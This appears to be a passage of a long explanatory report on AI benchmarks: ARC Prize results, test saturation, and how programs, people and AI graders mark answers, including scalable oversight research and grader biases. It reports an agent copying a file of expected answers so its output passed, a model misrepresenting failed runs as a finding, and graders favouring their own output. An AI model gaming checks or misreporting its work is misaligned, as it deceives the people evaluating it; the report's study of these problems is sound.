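The times are not strictly comparable, because the 91.25% came from a system that had to run offline on limited hardware, and Gemini 3 Deep Think had already scored 84.6%. Still, the shorter life of ARC-AGI-3 is a problem for the foundation, which relies on releasing a new version about once a year to replace exposed tests.

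### The 2026 competition

ARC Prize planned to announce the 2026 results on 4 December. Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* reports that 8,466 teams made 98,208 submissions across the ARC-AGI-2 and ARC-AGI-3 tracks.

Yi-Chia Chen, who competed under the name Fields Model, won the ARC-AGI-2 track with 91.25%. EconoTimes' *Chen’s ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026) also reports this score and calls his award the first ARC-AGI grand prize. Four teams passed the 85% threshold and shared a further $150,000.

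In January 2026, *ARC Prize 2025* had judged that better engineering could probably reach the accuracy needed for the grand prize, but that solving the puzzles efficiently would require new scientific ideas. The results suggest that engineering went further than the foundation expected. Frieder reached 87.22% on the competition's public leaderboard in twelve hours with four graphics processors. The system combined an open model, compressed to fit the hardware, with many smaller improvements, and Frieder attributes the result to the combination rather than to any one component.

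Tufa Labs won the ARC-AGI-3 track with a score of 72.56%, Chen came second, and nobody won the $700,000 grand prize. Direct exposure to the test environments probably doesn't explain the winning score, since those environments were private and the systems ran offline.

Practice on similar material is harder to rule out. One of Frieder's two final submissions in each track used a model trained by reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that earns a reward. Frieder did not train any model on the test environments, but the system was still built for ARC-AGI. The competition allows such preparation, but the official leaderboard is meant to discount it.

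One of the three winners of the first milestone prize told ARC Prize that testing a system on the public environments did not reliably predict its leaderboard score.

### Signs that a test is used up

Top scores clustering near the maximum are the clearest sign that a test is used up. With 55 environments, failing one completely lowers the score by 1.8 points, which is more than the 1.4-point gap between Gemini 4 Carbon (99.1%) and Claude Fable 5.2 (97.7%).

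Another sign is that systems with very narrow abilities start to do well. The Tiny Recursive Model, which won the foundation's 2025 paper prize, has only 7 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network), while leading language models have many billions. It scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on ARC-AGI-2. A year later, a model with 76 million parameters scored 35.69% on the ARC-AGI-2 public leaderboard.

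*Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (Case and Danger, 2026) describes a program with no neural network. It solved 13.33% of the public ARC-AGI-2 evaluation puzzles, using 30 seconds of processor time for each. None of these scores is close to the maximum, but they show that a system can solve a good share of the puzzles without anything like general intelligence.

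A more direct check is to write new items that are as easy for people as the old ones and see whether models' scores fall. o3 scored much lower on ARC-AGI-2 than on ARC-AGI-1, but the new puzzles were also harder for people, so the drop does not isolate the effect of earlier exposure.

A test can be used up for some systems and still be useful for others. ARC-AGI-3 no longer distinguishes among the best models with Provider Adapters, but it still distinguishes among models in the Standard harness and among systems that run offline.

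### Why ARC Prize does not call it AGI

*ARC-AGI-3* defines beating the benchmark as matching human action efficiency, on average, across private environments that are new to the system. With the Provider Adapter, Astra did this on the semi-private half. ARC Prize called the result meaningful progress but wrote, "we are not claiming that it is AGI". It had already said at the launch that a near-perfect score would not prove AGI.

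Chollet and Kamradt use a much stricter criterion for AGI, which is met when nobody can still devise tasks that are easy for people and hard for AI. A perfect score on one benchmark cannot meet it, because another benchmark might still reveal a gap. It is also hard to confirm, since designers may have failed to think of the right task.

A high score on ARC-AGI-3 shows that a system can learn unfamiliar games of this kind with few actions. It does not show how much similar practice the system had in training, or how well it would learn in settings without fixed rules and goals. According to Faisal, the organisers cited recent mathematics as a sign of broader ability, including a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge produced with Claude, and said that such work draws on the same abilities as ARC-AGI-3, such as planning and exploration. The proof is separate, strong evidence that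 AI can do far more than play small games. A model's ARC-AGI-3 score would not have predicted it.

### ARC-AGI-4 and the difficulty of marking inventions

ARC Prize plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in the first quarter of 2027. Faisal reports that it will target what the organisers call the "invention gap", with tasks that require coming up with new ideas instead of applying known ones. In September, ARC Prize had said it was exploring how to test open-ended innovation and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems.

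Such tasks may be much harder to mark, because an invention has no stored answer or win condition for a program to check. The marker has to decide whether an unexpected idea works and whether it is new, which requires knowing what others have done.

In October 2026, the mathematics project First Proof brought thirty experts together for two days to grade five AI systems' solutions to ten research problems (First Proof, 2026). That is 60 person-days of work for at most 50 solutions. Running GPT-6 Astra on all ten problems cost $36. The experts also checked whether the solutions credited earlier work, and found adequate citations in only four of Astra's ten. The problems already had human solutions of at most 12 pages, which an open-ended task would not have.

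A program could still grade some inventions by their results. If the task is to write a faster sorting program, for example, a computer can time each attempt without analyzing how it works. But a method copied from a textbook would get the same credit as a new one that ran equally fast.

It may also be difficult to keep the tasks easy for people, as they were in the earlier versions, because few people could invent something new to the world during a 90-minute session. ARC Prize could instead ask for ideas that are new to the solver, but it would then need to know what a model had already seen in training.

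Even a good invention task may stop testing invention once someone publishes a successful answer, because later models can learn that answer and repeat it. First Proof uses new problems in every round, and the next round is due in January 2027.

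## Deciding whether a program, a person or an AI should mark the answers

ARC-AGI-3 needs no grader because each environment detects a win automatically and software counts the actions. Most work that people want from AI has no such automatic signal of success, so anyone who builds a test of it has to choose who or what will mark the answers.

If a program can decide whether an answer is right, the designer should use one. A program requires the least trust, since anybody can inspect its rule and it gives the same mark every time. If no program can decide, people should mark the answers, provided they can mark enough of them at an acceptable cost. If they can't, an AI grader (a language model that marks another system's answers) has to do some of the marking, and the designer must decide which part.

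A single benchmark may need more than one grading method. *JFinBench* (2026), built from Japanese financial certification exams, uses a pattern-matching program to extract multiple-choice answers, with an AI grader as a fallback for malformed responses. For forms with up to about 40 blanks, the score is the share of blanks that match the key. An AI grader marks the short answers, where different wordings can be equivalent. It also marks the essays, counting how many of the key's main points each response covers.

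### When a program can decide

Besides win conditions, the usual programmatic checks are exact match against a key, proof checkers, and unit tests, which run code on chosen inputs and compare the results with the expected ones. None of these requires judgment during marking because the designers made the judgments in advance, but any mistakes the designers made remain in the test. Phan and colleagues cite a July 2025 analysis by FutureHouse, a research organisation, that concluded about 30% of the chemistry and biology answers in Humanity's Last Exam are likely wrong. A program that uses such a key will consistently reject some correct answers.

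A program may also pass a system that didn't do the work. Scale AI, a company that builds tests for AI agents, describes a task that called for two financial risk reports. The agent skipped the analysis, opened the file with the expected answers and copied them word for word, and its output passed. ARC Prize's replay harness exploits the same weakness. Checking the result doesn't show how the system got it, so the designer has to keep the answers where the system can't access them or inspect the record of what it did.

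Humanity's Last Exam is close to the limit of what a program can mark, because even a short answer can be written in more than one way. *ReasonBENCH* (2025) reports that the exam's makers recommend OpenAI's o3-mini for comparing responses with the answer key. This small model from early 2025 could answer only a minority of the questions itself, but it can mark much stronger models because it only has to recognise when two expressions mean the same thing.

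Designers can sometimes make a criterion precise enough for a program to check. For example, a program can check that a report contains a certain total, within a stated tolerance. *ExecRubrics* (2026), which turns written criteria into executable checks, gives "does not overstate certainty" as an example of a criterion that still needs a judge. A designer could instead require the response to contain the word "may", but a model could use the word and still be overconfident.

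### When people can mark enough answers

OpenAI's GDPval tests models on ordinary professional work, such as preparing a profit-and-loss statement for a concert tour. Experts in the relevant occupation marked work on the 220 tasks in its public subset (*GDPval*, 2025). They saw the request, the reference files and two or more pieces of finished work, which they ranked without knowing whether each came from a person or a model. Each comparison took over an hour on average, so comparing a new model with a human expert once on every task would take one person more than 220 hours, or over five working weeks.

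Even at that price, two experts comparing the same two pieces of work agreed only 71% of the time. If they had chosen at random, they would have agreed about 50% of the time. Careful experts can disagree because one accountant may value a clear layout and another a fuller explanation, but their disagreement still limits what anyone can conclude from a single comparison.

*EnterpriseVal* (2026), a proposed method for companies that want to test AI on their own work, would have at least two practitioners mark each task and a third settle disagreements. It relies on a measure only if the markers' agreement, Cohen's kappa, reaches 0.6. Kappa removes the agreement expected by chance:

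κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ),

where *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ the chance agreement. If chance agreement in GDPval is 50%, its experts' 71% gives a kappa of only 0.42. *EnterpriseVal* would respond by revising the rubric, the written list of criteria. That can help when markers read a criterion differently, but it won't settle a real difference of professional opinion.

Epoch AI avoided part of this problem by using the standard it already applies to its own employees. In the October round of the study (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*), six models received 11 tasks from five kinds of work: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and research design. Each model had its own workspace, a Google account and about as much background as a new employee would get. It had one attempt and no human help.

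In this test, a score of 100% means that Epoch could safely hand the task over to a model. The top scorers, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria on average. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) warn against reading this as 65% of the way to automation, because the models may have met the easier criteria. In one pilot experiment, Astra set the output limit so low that 22% of the runs could not return any answer, then presented these failures as a key finding about the models under test. A marker who checked only for a completed experiment and a clear finding might have passed this work.

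*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports the next round, held in November. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, a gap that automatic scores had missed, since the two roughly tie on the index that Epoch calculates from many benchmarks. None of the six models met the employee standard on any task, but two Claude models reached the level Epoch expects of a contractor in analysing a data centre. A handful of tasks from one employer can't show how the models would do in other jobs, and the 17-point gap might shrink with a different selection. But Epoch knows exactly what it would accept from a colleague, and few outside markers would know that.

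People can mark tests of this size, but First Proof's October round is probably about as large as a volunteer project can manage. A developer who wants to test every new version of a model needs a faster method.

### What an AI grader can take over

HealthBench, another OpenAI benchmark, divides the work between physicians and a model. It has 5,000 realistic conversations about health, and physicians wrote a separate rubric for each. According to *Rubrics as Privileged Information for Open-Ended Generation* (2026), a rubric contains 11.4 criteria on average. Each criterion describes something a response should include or avoid, and is worth a number of points. The AI grader, originally GPT-4.1, decides only whether the response meets each criterion.

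Suppose a rubric gives 7 points for advising emergency care and 3 for asking about current medication, and takes away 5 for recommending an unsafe dose. A response that advises emergency care but also recommends the unsafe dose gets 2 of the 10 available points, or 20%. The physicians decided in advance how serious the dose error is, so the grader only has to notice it.

Marking one model takes about 57,000 decisions, at an average of 11.4 criteria per conversation. A physician who spent a minute on each decision would need 950 hours. With an AI grader, physicians only have to write the rubrics, which other researchers can then reuse. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) applied the rubrics to 3,474 of the AI-written summaries that Google shows above its search results, sending GPT-4.1 a separate request for each of 41,180 criteria.

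*GAPS* (2025) objects that physicians chose and weighted the rubrics' criteria by hand, with no transparent reason for ranking one above another and no formal link to the medical evidence. It instead generates criteria automatically from authoritative guidelines, which makes each one easier to trace. But a real patient often has a combination of problems that no guideline covers, so a physician's judgment may be worth having even when it is hard to justify.

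Applying the criteria is the easier part to test, because physicians have marked a large sample of responses. *MeditronFO* (2026) used this sample to check a newer grader, Gemma-4-31B. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the model scored 0.698 against the physicians' marks, while the physicians scored 0.672 against one another. The model's higher score does not mean it has better medical judgment, because a grader that always gave the most common opinion would agree with individual physicians more often than they agree with one another, even where the common opinion was wrong.

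Changing the grader can also change a model's score. *MeditronFO* marked OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b with a different grader from the one OpenAI used. The paper's score was 6.4 points lower than OpenAI's on one part of HealthBench but higher on other parts, so no single correction would make the two sets of scores comparable.

Grading on GDPval has also moved from experts toward AI models. An experimental grader trained for the benchmark agreed with the experts 66% of the time, while the experts agreed with each other 71% of the time. Later users have mostly relied on general-purpose models. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026) used Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite to compare AI work with an expert's, without telling it which was which and balancing the order in which the two appeared. In a check with two other small models, each pair of graders agreed 72–77% of the time.

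An offshoot called GDPval-AA, now in version 2.1, uses AI comparisons to rank models with Elo ratings, the system used in chess. *WorkFactory* (2026) includes the grader's instructions for its own run of this test, which say that a submission's claim to be correct is not proof. It reports a rating of 1612 for its best model, with a 95% interval from 1594 to 1631. The interval shows how far the rating might move with a different sample of tasks, but it would be just as narrow if the grader consistently preferred something that experts dislike.

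How far an AI grader can be trusted depends heavily on what it has to mark against. *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) had a strong model turn existing exams into questions with rubrics, then compared a panel of graders. The choice of grader accounted for only 0.2% of the variation in scores. Replacing the whole panel with its cheapest members changed an answer's score by 0.019 on average. When graders had neither the rubric nor the official answer, reliability collapsed, scores rose, and the amount of effort the grader put in began to matter.

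The wording of the criteria matters too. In *MKA* (2026), a benchmark of professional tasks, three experts and an AI grader each judged whether work met criteria such as a computed value or a required field. The experts agreed almost unanimously, with a kappa of 0.996, and the AI grader's kappa against them was 0.911, which corresponds to about 96% raw agreement. The researchers had filtered the criteria to focus on factual, quantitative and structural requirements, so we can infer little from the result about grading style or judgment.

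RAND, a policy research organisation, compared several automatic grading methods on collections that included student essays and biology questions. Giving the model a single rubric reduced errors more consistently than more complex methods did. In several cases, the single-rubric method was at least as accurate as human graders without specialist training. These results support a fairly limited role for AI graders, in which they apply standards that a competent person has already written down.

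### Answers that no available person can check

A model may produce work that no available expert can judge, or more work than the experts have time to read. Marking is still possible if checking an answer is much easier than finding it.

Factoring is a simple example. A person could look for two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is 8,051 by dividing it by each prime number in turn, and would succeed at the 23rd, which is 83. Checking the answer, 83 × 97, takes one multiplication. The difference between finding and checking can be much larger for proofs. If there are ten plausible moves at each of 20 steps, a search may have to cover 10²⁰ possible routes, but a reader of the finished proof checks only 20 steps.

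Lean, a programming language for mathematics, lets a computer check proofs. The author, human or AI, writes the theorem and its proof as code. A small core program called the kernel then checks that every step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. The result doesn't depend on who wrote the proof, how they found it or whether anyone understands it. A marker can therefore check work by a much more capable author without being intelligent itself.

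In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers at once. Marking them at First Proof's rate, more than a day of expert time per solution, would take over 860 person-days. About 45% of the papers came with code for the proof checker Lean, according to Xena's blog post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). OpenAI has since retracted three papers because of a sign error, which a tired reader can miss but a proof checker would catch. None of the three had Lean code.

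### What a proof checker leaves to people

The kernel checks that the proof establishes the formal statement. It can't check that the statement means what the author intended.

Lean's natural numbers include no negatives, so subtraction stops at zero and 3 − 5 equals 0. One can therefore prove in Lean that *n* − (*n* + 1) = 0 for every natural number *n*. The proof is valid, but somebody who reads the minus sign in the usual way will misunderstand what it proves. A theorem can also be true because its conditions contradict each other. For example, any claim about all even primes greater than 2 is true, since there aren't any.

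The same issue arose with OpenAI's proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory exists. Physicists use theories of this type to describe the forces inside atomic nuclei, but nobody had shown that the four-dimensional theory is a well-defined mathematical object. A committee of five theoretical physicists and mathematicians reviewed the proof. In early November, its members were comparing the definitions and statements in the Lean code with the standard ones in physics and mathematics (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026, *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*).

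In a statement of 25 November, Douglas and colleagues report that the formal theorem was at first "a bit too weak" to establish that the theory OpenAI had constructed was Yang–Mills theory. The committee wrote stronger tests, and the submission passed them. A computer had already checked that the proof was valid, so the members needed their expertise to decide what a proof of the announced result would have to show.

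The committee also found that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier work that the construction builds on. A proof checker could not have detected this, because a theorem's validity does not depend on who thought of it first. Proof checkers also cannot determine whether a result is interesting.

Lean code written by AI also needs some technical checks. An author can add an axiom, which is an assumption that Lean accepts without proof, so a dishonest or careless author could assume the very thing to be proved. Lean can list the axioms behind a theorem, but someone has to look at the list. The kernel has also had a soundness bug, an error that could let it accept an invalid proof. Xena concludes that Lean code is strong evidence once it has passed suitable tests, and notes that in November nobody had yet run these tests systematically on OpenAI's papers.

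This is still far less work than checking the proofs by hand. A theorem and its definitions may take up one page when the proof takes up hundreds, and a person has to read that page carefully only once, no matter how many proofs of the theorem models write.

### Helping weak markers judge strong work

Most work can't be formalised. No program can prove that a research plan is promising or that a legal opinion gives the right weight to each precedent. Researchers have proposed several ways to help people, or models that people already trust, judge such work when they couldn't do it alone. The field calls this scalable oversight.

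One proposal is to give human markers an AI critique of each answer. Markers may miss a flaw in a long answer but can often confirm it once it is pointed out. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese et al., 2024) describes a model trained at OpenAI to criticise code. On code with naturally occurring errors, people preferred the model's critiques to human ones 63% of the time, and it caught more bugs than paid human reviewers did, though it also reported bugs that did not exist. People working with the model raised fewer false alarms than the model alone and caught a similar number of real bugs.

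In a newer study of business problems, *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026), human markers wrote their own checklist and graded a solution before they saw an AI-written rubric and an AI grader's score. The human and AI scores agreed only moderately, with a rank correlation of 0.54, where 1 would mean that both ranked the solutions in the same order. But after seeing the AI's marking, the markers called 96% of its scores acceptable or mainly acceptable, and in 74% of cases they rated its score as equal to or better than their own.

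The AI may have pointed out things the markers had missed. The markers may also have deferred to a confident explanation, which would make critiques dangerous when people most need them. Researchers could distinguish these effects by inserting deliberately wrong AI marks and counting how many the markers accept.

Debate is meant to protect the marker from a one-sided critique. In *AI Safety via Debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed having two models argue for opposing answers while a weaker judge picks the winner. They hoped that a lie would be harder to defend than to expose. Suppose two models dispute the result of a calculation with 1,024 steps. They compare their values at the halfway point. If the values agree, the error is in the second half, and if not, it is in the first. After ten rounds, they have narrowed the dispute to a single step, which the judge can check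 without following the rest.

Experiments have given debate qualified support. Khan and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, had models argue over questions about stories that the judges could not read. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time with debate and 60% without it. When weaker models were the judges, they were right 76% of the time with debate and 48% without it. A program verified the debaters' quotations from the stories, so the judges had some reliable evidence.

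That design gave the debaters information the judge lacked. The benefit of debate is less clear when the judge has all the information and lacks only ability, which is closer to the situation of someone marking work beyond their level. *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (Kenton et al., 2024) also included tasks in mathematics, coding and logic, where debate had mixed results compared with letting the judge answer alone. Barnes and Christiano (2020) had described another difficulty, the obfuscated arguments problem, in which a dishonest debater can present a long argument containing an error that neither the judge nor the honest debater can locate. Halving works for a calculation because each step has a definite value, but few arguments about law or policy have that structure.

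A third approach uses weaker graders to supervise stronger models. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns and colleagues (2023) trained GPT-4 on labels from a much weaker model, about as capable as GPT-2. With a modified training method, GPT-4 performed close to GPT-3.5 on language tasks, so it had done more than learn the weaker model's mistakes. A strong grader trained on imperfect human marks might likewise mark better than the people who supplied them. The method worked much less well at predicting which of two replies people would prefer, which is the task closest to marking open-ended work.

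A trusted model could also supervise a slightly stronger one, which then supervises the next, and so on. *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (Engels et al., 2025) estimated how often such a chain would succeed when the final model is 400 Elo points above the first supervisor, a gap at which the stronger side in chess would score about 91%. The estimated success rate was 52% for debate and between 9% and 14% for three other games, including one in which the supervisor had to find a hidden flaw in code.

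All of these experiments used models far weaker than those of late 2026. Today's critics should find more errors, but debaters should also hide them better, so it isn't obvious which way the results would change.

### Whether AI has to grade AI

One practical reason to use AI graders is the volume of marking. Grading one model on HealthBench takes 57,000 decisions, and developers test many versions of many models. Experts are also scarce, and fewer people can judge the models' work as the models improve. Human marking is less reliable than it may seem, since GDPval's experts often disagreed. If benchmarks instead test only what a program can mark, they will leave out most professional work, and developers will have little reason to make models better at it.

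The objection to AI graders is that somebody has to check their marks. A second AI grader helps only if it makes different mistakes. Models learn from similar data, so three graders may agree because they all make the same mistake. They may also favour work like their own. Hong found that the models in Epoch's November study preferred their own output to better human work. If those models had marked the study, they would probably have scored higher, and Epoch might have missed its main finding.

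This regress can end with something other than another opinion. In mathematics a proof checker can end it, and in other fields a real outcome can, such as whether a repaired program runs, if it arrives in time. Where neither is available, people can mark a random sample of the work. *EnterpriseVal* proposes that an AI grader mark hundreds of outputs and experts mark a few dozen of the same ones, so that the difference between their marks can be used to correct the AI grader's total. AI still grades AI, but people set the standard and measure how far the grader departs from it.

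The arrangement fails when experts can't mark even a few dozen answers. Researchers can then test a grader on older problems with known answers, which they withhold from it. This assumes that a grader that recognises good solutions to old problems will also recognise good solutions to new ones. That assumption is weakest for the most original work, because a grader that has learned from old solutions may mark a new idea as a mistake.

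## How an AI grader works and where its marks go wrong

An AI grader is usually an ordinary language model given a prompt that contains the question, the answer to be marked, marking instructions and, in most cases, a reference answer or a rubric. The model writes a reply, and a program extracts the mark from it.

Using language models as graders became popular after Zheng and colleagues published *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* in 2023. According to *Who Judges Matters* (2026), early studies found that these graders agreed closely with people but favoured longer answers, their own answers and answers in certain positions. All three problems persist in newer models, though their size varies greatly.

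### One answer, from question to mark

Choi, Son and colleagues (2026), in *What Users Leave Unsaid*, built a benchmark from 653 questions that people had posted with pictures on Korean websites. In one, a driver has circled a device near the steering wheel and asks what it is for. The rubric covers whether the answer identifies the device as a driver monitoring system and whether it explains that the system monitors the driver for drowsiness and distraction.

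Suppose a model replies, "It's a camera that checks whether you are getting sleepy or looking away from the road." The grader, GPT-5 Mini, takes each criterion in turn, quoting the relevant line of the answer, giving a short justification, and choosing between met (1 point), partly met (0.5) and not met (0). It might decide that the answer partly meets the first criterion, because it describes the device without naming the system, and fully meets the second. The answer would then get 1.5 of 2 points, or 75%.

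The benchmark score is the average of these percentages, so a question with one criterion counts as much as a question with five. If a model meets the single criterion on one question and one of the five criteria on another, it scores 60% across the two, although it met only two of the six criteria.

The quoted line lets a person see what the grader relied on, but the rubric leaves room for judgment. A stricter grader could give the answer 50% because of the missing name, and a more generous one could give it 100%.

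The program can also fail to extract a mark, because a model sometimes ignores the required format. In Kohli (2026), *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, this happened in fewer than one in a thousand judgments, and the program assigned those a random label. A model may also give different marks when it sees the same answer twice, which is a larger source of noise. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) cites studies in which graders repeated their verdict more than 95% of the time at temperature 0, the setting with the least randomness, but as little as 70% at temperature 1.

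### The variants and what they cost

Graders can give each answer a single score, compare answers in pairs, or mark one criterion at a time. The choice affects the cost, which depends mainly on the number of calls (separate requests to the grader). The table shows how many calls each method would need to mark eight models on 200 questions, with ten criteria per question.

| Method | Calls |
|---|---|
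| Ranking all eight answers to a question at once | 200 |
| Single score for each answer | 1,600 |
| Single score from each of three graders | 4,800 |
| Every pair of answers, in both orders | 11,200 |
| Every criterion separately | 16,000 |

In April 2026, the graders that Norman and colleagues tested cost between $0.15 and $5 per million input tokens. If a call uses 2,000 input tokens, the most expensive grader costs one cent per call, so single scores would cost $16, pairwise comparison $112 and separate criteria $160. The cheapest grader would cost about 3% as much. Long written reasoning adds to the price, and calls that contain several answers use more tokens.

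Scoring each answer separately takes few calls, but the grader has to interpret what a 3 or a 4 means. Pairwise comparison avoids this problem because the grader only picks the better answer. But it can't show whether either answer is good enough, and the number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of models. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (Zarei, Chang and colleagues, 2026) used 2,400 calls per grader to compare four models on 200 newspaper articles.

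Marking each criterion gives the most detailed result, and a designer can reduce the number of model calls by putting the whole rubric into one prompt. Ranking all the answers at once needs the fewest calls, but the grader has to consider eight answers together.

Some graders can also use tools, for example to run a program or open a file. Zhuge and colleagues (2024) called this approach "agent-as-a-judge". In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) asked twelve models to decide whether pieces of code would pass particular tests just by reading the code. The models' accuracy ranged from 46% to 97%. A grader with tools could have run the tests instead. Tools make grading slower and more expensive, since the grader may need several calls for one answer. With tools, the result depends on the grader's harness as well as its model.

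### The choice of scale

For single scores, the designer also has to choose a scale. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, had twelve graduate students and six models score the same 150 items on three scales. Agreement between the average human and average model scores, where 1 is perfect, was 0.853 on the 0–5 scale, 0.840 on 0–100 and 0.805 on 0–10.

It isn't clear why the 0–10 scale did worst. Raters could use fractions on every scale, so 0–5 offered just as many possible scores. The students also agreed with one another slightly less on 0–10, so part of the effect may come from their ratings.

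The best scale differed between tasks: 0–10 for the open-ended questions of MT-Bench and 0–100 for judging how similar two sentences are, although each result rests on only 25 items. The choice of grader mattered much more than the scale. On the 0–5 scale, agreement with the students was 0.816 for GPT-4o and 0.596 for a small Mistral model.

A designer can use 0–5 as a default but should not change scales halfway through a project, because doubling a score out of 5 doesn't reliably give the score the same grader would have chosen out of 10. After conversion to a common range, the models' scores on the three scales agreed at about 0.95 for toxic language but only 0.74 for MT-Bench.

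### Order of presentation

When a grader compares two answers, swapping their order should not change which one wins. Zarei and colleagues had graders compare summaries of similar length in both orders and required them to choose a winner each time. The verdict changed in 24% to 53% of the pairs, depending on the grader and the prompt's layout.

*Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that position matters most when the answers are close in quality. The summaries in Zarei's study were nearly paraphrases of one another, so a grader that had to pick one may have chosen by position.

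The same model can favour the first answer in one study and the second in another. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), the answer GPT-4o-mini saw first won on 21 of 29 questions. In *BayesJudge* (2026), the same model favoured the second answer in 273 of the 300 cases in which it chose the same position both times.

The layout of the prompt may explain some of these differences. Zarei and colleagues placed the article either before or after the two summaries, and graders favored the summary next to the article in seven of eight combinations of grader and layout. When the article came first, DeepSeek-V3.1 chose whichever summary came first in both orders of the summaries for 52% of the pairs, and whichever came second for 1%. When the article came last, it chose the second in both orders for 26% and the first for 7%.

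Norman and colleagues report much smaller figures for 21 graders, but they measured how far the first position's share of wins was from 50%. The results ranged from 0.2 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 19.2 for Qwen 3 8B, with GPT-5.4 at 8.3. In this measure, errors that favor the first position can cancel out errors that favor the second. In one of Zarei's tests, GPT-4o-mini chose whichever summary came first in both orders for 10.7% of the pairs, and whichever came second in both orders for 17.3%. Its verdict depended on the order in 28% of the pairs, but the first position's share of wins was only 3.3 points below 50%.

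Repeating the same call does not reveal position bias. Two of the graders in Norman's study gave almost the same verdicts every time and still had a position bias of more than 10 points.

The usual remedy is to run each comparison in both orders. *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026), for example, counts a win only if the same answer wins in both orders. This doubles the number of comparisons and leaves some pairs undecided.

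Zarei and colleagues also let graders answer "Equal" and had them analyse the summaries on each criterion before comparing them. Together, these changes reduced disagreement between the two orders by 44–65%. Much of the reduction came from graders calling the summaries equal in both orders, and the same summary won in both orders in only 9–29% of comparisons. Ties may be the right result for summaries that are nearly alike, but the study had no human verdicts to confirm this. Adding the "Equal" option without the analysis often increased disagreement.

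### Length and style

A longer answer can include more relevant facts, so a grader may be right to favour it, but the grader is biased if it rewards length that adds nothing.

In Zarei's study, the longer summary won 74% of the decided comparisons when the models wrote without a length limit, although the winners were on average only 13–14 words longer than the losers. The researchers then set a target of 10% of the article's length, and a program counted the words and sent each summary back for revision until it was close enough. The longer summary's share of wins fell to 57%. Some of that drop may reflect lost information, since the revisions could also change the content.

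Norman and colleagues found that length had almost no effect on graders' verdicts. The correlation between the difference in length and the verdict was below 0.011 for all 21 graders, compared with about 0.25 for the unrestricted summaries in Zarei's study. Both studies included GPT-4o-mini as a grader, so better models cannot fully explain the gap. The tasks and instructions probably mattered more, so a small effect on one benchmark does not guarantee a small effect on another.

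An AI grader can give a long answer a high score even when it doesn't address the question. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) cites a study by Alvarez-Arenas and colleagues in which long medical answers still received high scores after the researchers paired them with unrelated questions.

Graders also respond to how an answer is written. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) cites several studies in which AI graders gave lower scores to text in languages with little training data. Designers can reduce such effects by setting a common length and format, and by having the grader check for specific content instead of judging overall quality. If brevity matters to the user, it can have its own criterion.

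### Leniency and excessive strictness

Without a reference answer, an AI grader has to rely on its own knowledge, so it may accept a wrong answer that sounds plausible. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) gave models the same difficult questions with and without answer options. They scored the multiple-choice answers against a key and had AI graders mark the free-text answers without one. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the smaller Qwen2.5-7B's free-text answers correct, although the smaller model had scored only 41% on the multiple-choice version. Answer options usually make a question easier, so the true share of correct free-text answers was probably no higher than 41%.

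A lenient grader makes models harder to tell apart, even if it is equally lenient with all of them. Suppose it accepts every right answer and half of the wrong ones. Two models that answer 40% and 60% of questions correctly would then score 70% and 80%, so the gap between them shrinks from 20 points to 10.

A grader can also be too strict, for example by rejecting a correct paraphrase because its wording differs from the reference answer. Excessive strictness is harder to measure on open-ended work, where a low mark may be deserved. The 6.4-point drop on one part of HealthBench in *MeditronFO* shows how much strictness can vary between graders, but not which grader was right.

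A reference answer helps with both problems, as do examples of work that narrowly passes and work that narrowly fails. Telling a grader to be strict is riskier, because the grader may reject more right answers along with the wrong ones.

### Self-preference

A model that ranks its own answer first may be biased, or its answer may be the best. Researchers have distinguished these cases in several ways. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) compares a model's marks for its own answers with reference judgments of their quality. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) tests whether a model favours its own bad answer more than an equally bad answer from another model.

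Ansari and colleagues had eight recent models answer 620 questions from practising doctors. Each model then ranked all eight answers to each question without knowing which model had written each one. On average, a model placed its own answer 1.22 positions higher than the other seven did. All eight models favoured their own answers, including some whose answers were among the weakest. Revealing the models' names reduced the effect slightly, by 0.09 positions.

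This may partly reflect different judgments about treatment, since a model that rates one treatment best will recommend it in its own answer and give higher marks to any answer that recommends it. The comparison may also understate the bias, because the other seven graders always included one model from the same company, and that model might share the preference.

Pombal and colleagues avoided differences of opinion by using criteria that a program can check, such as whether a text contains no commas. When code failed a test, GPT-5 was 20 times as likely to pass it wrongly if GPT-5 had written it as it was if an unrelated model had. But GPT-5 was right in 97% of its decisions overall, so the ratio makes the problem look bigger than it is. Most of the other ratios were below 2.3, and a few were below 1, which means the model was harder on its own work. A model may also miss its own bug because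 it misreads the task in the same way when writing the code and when grading it.

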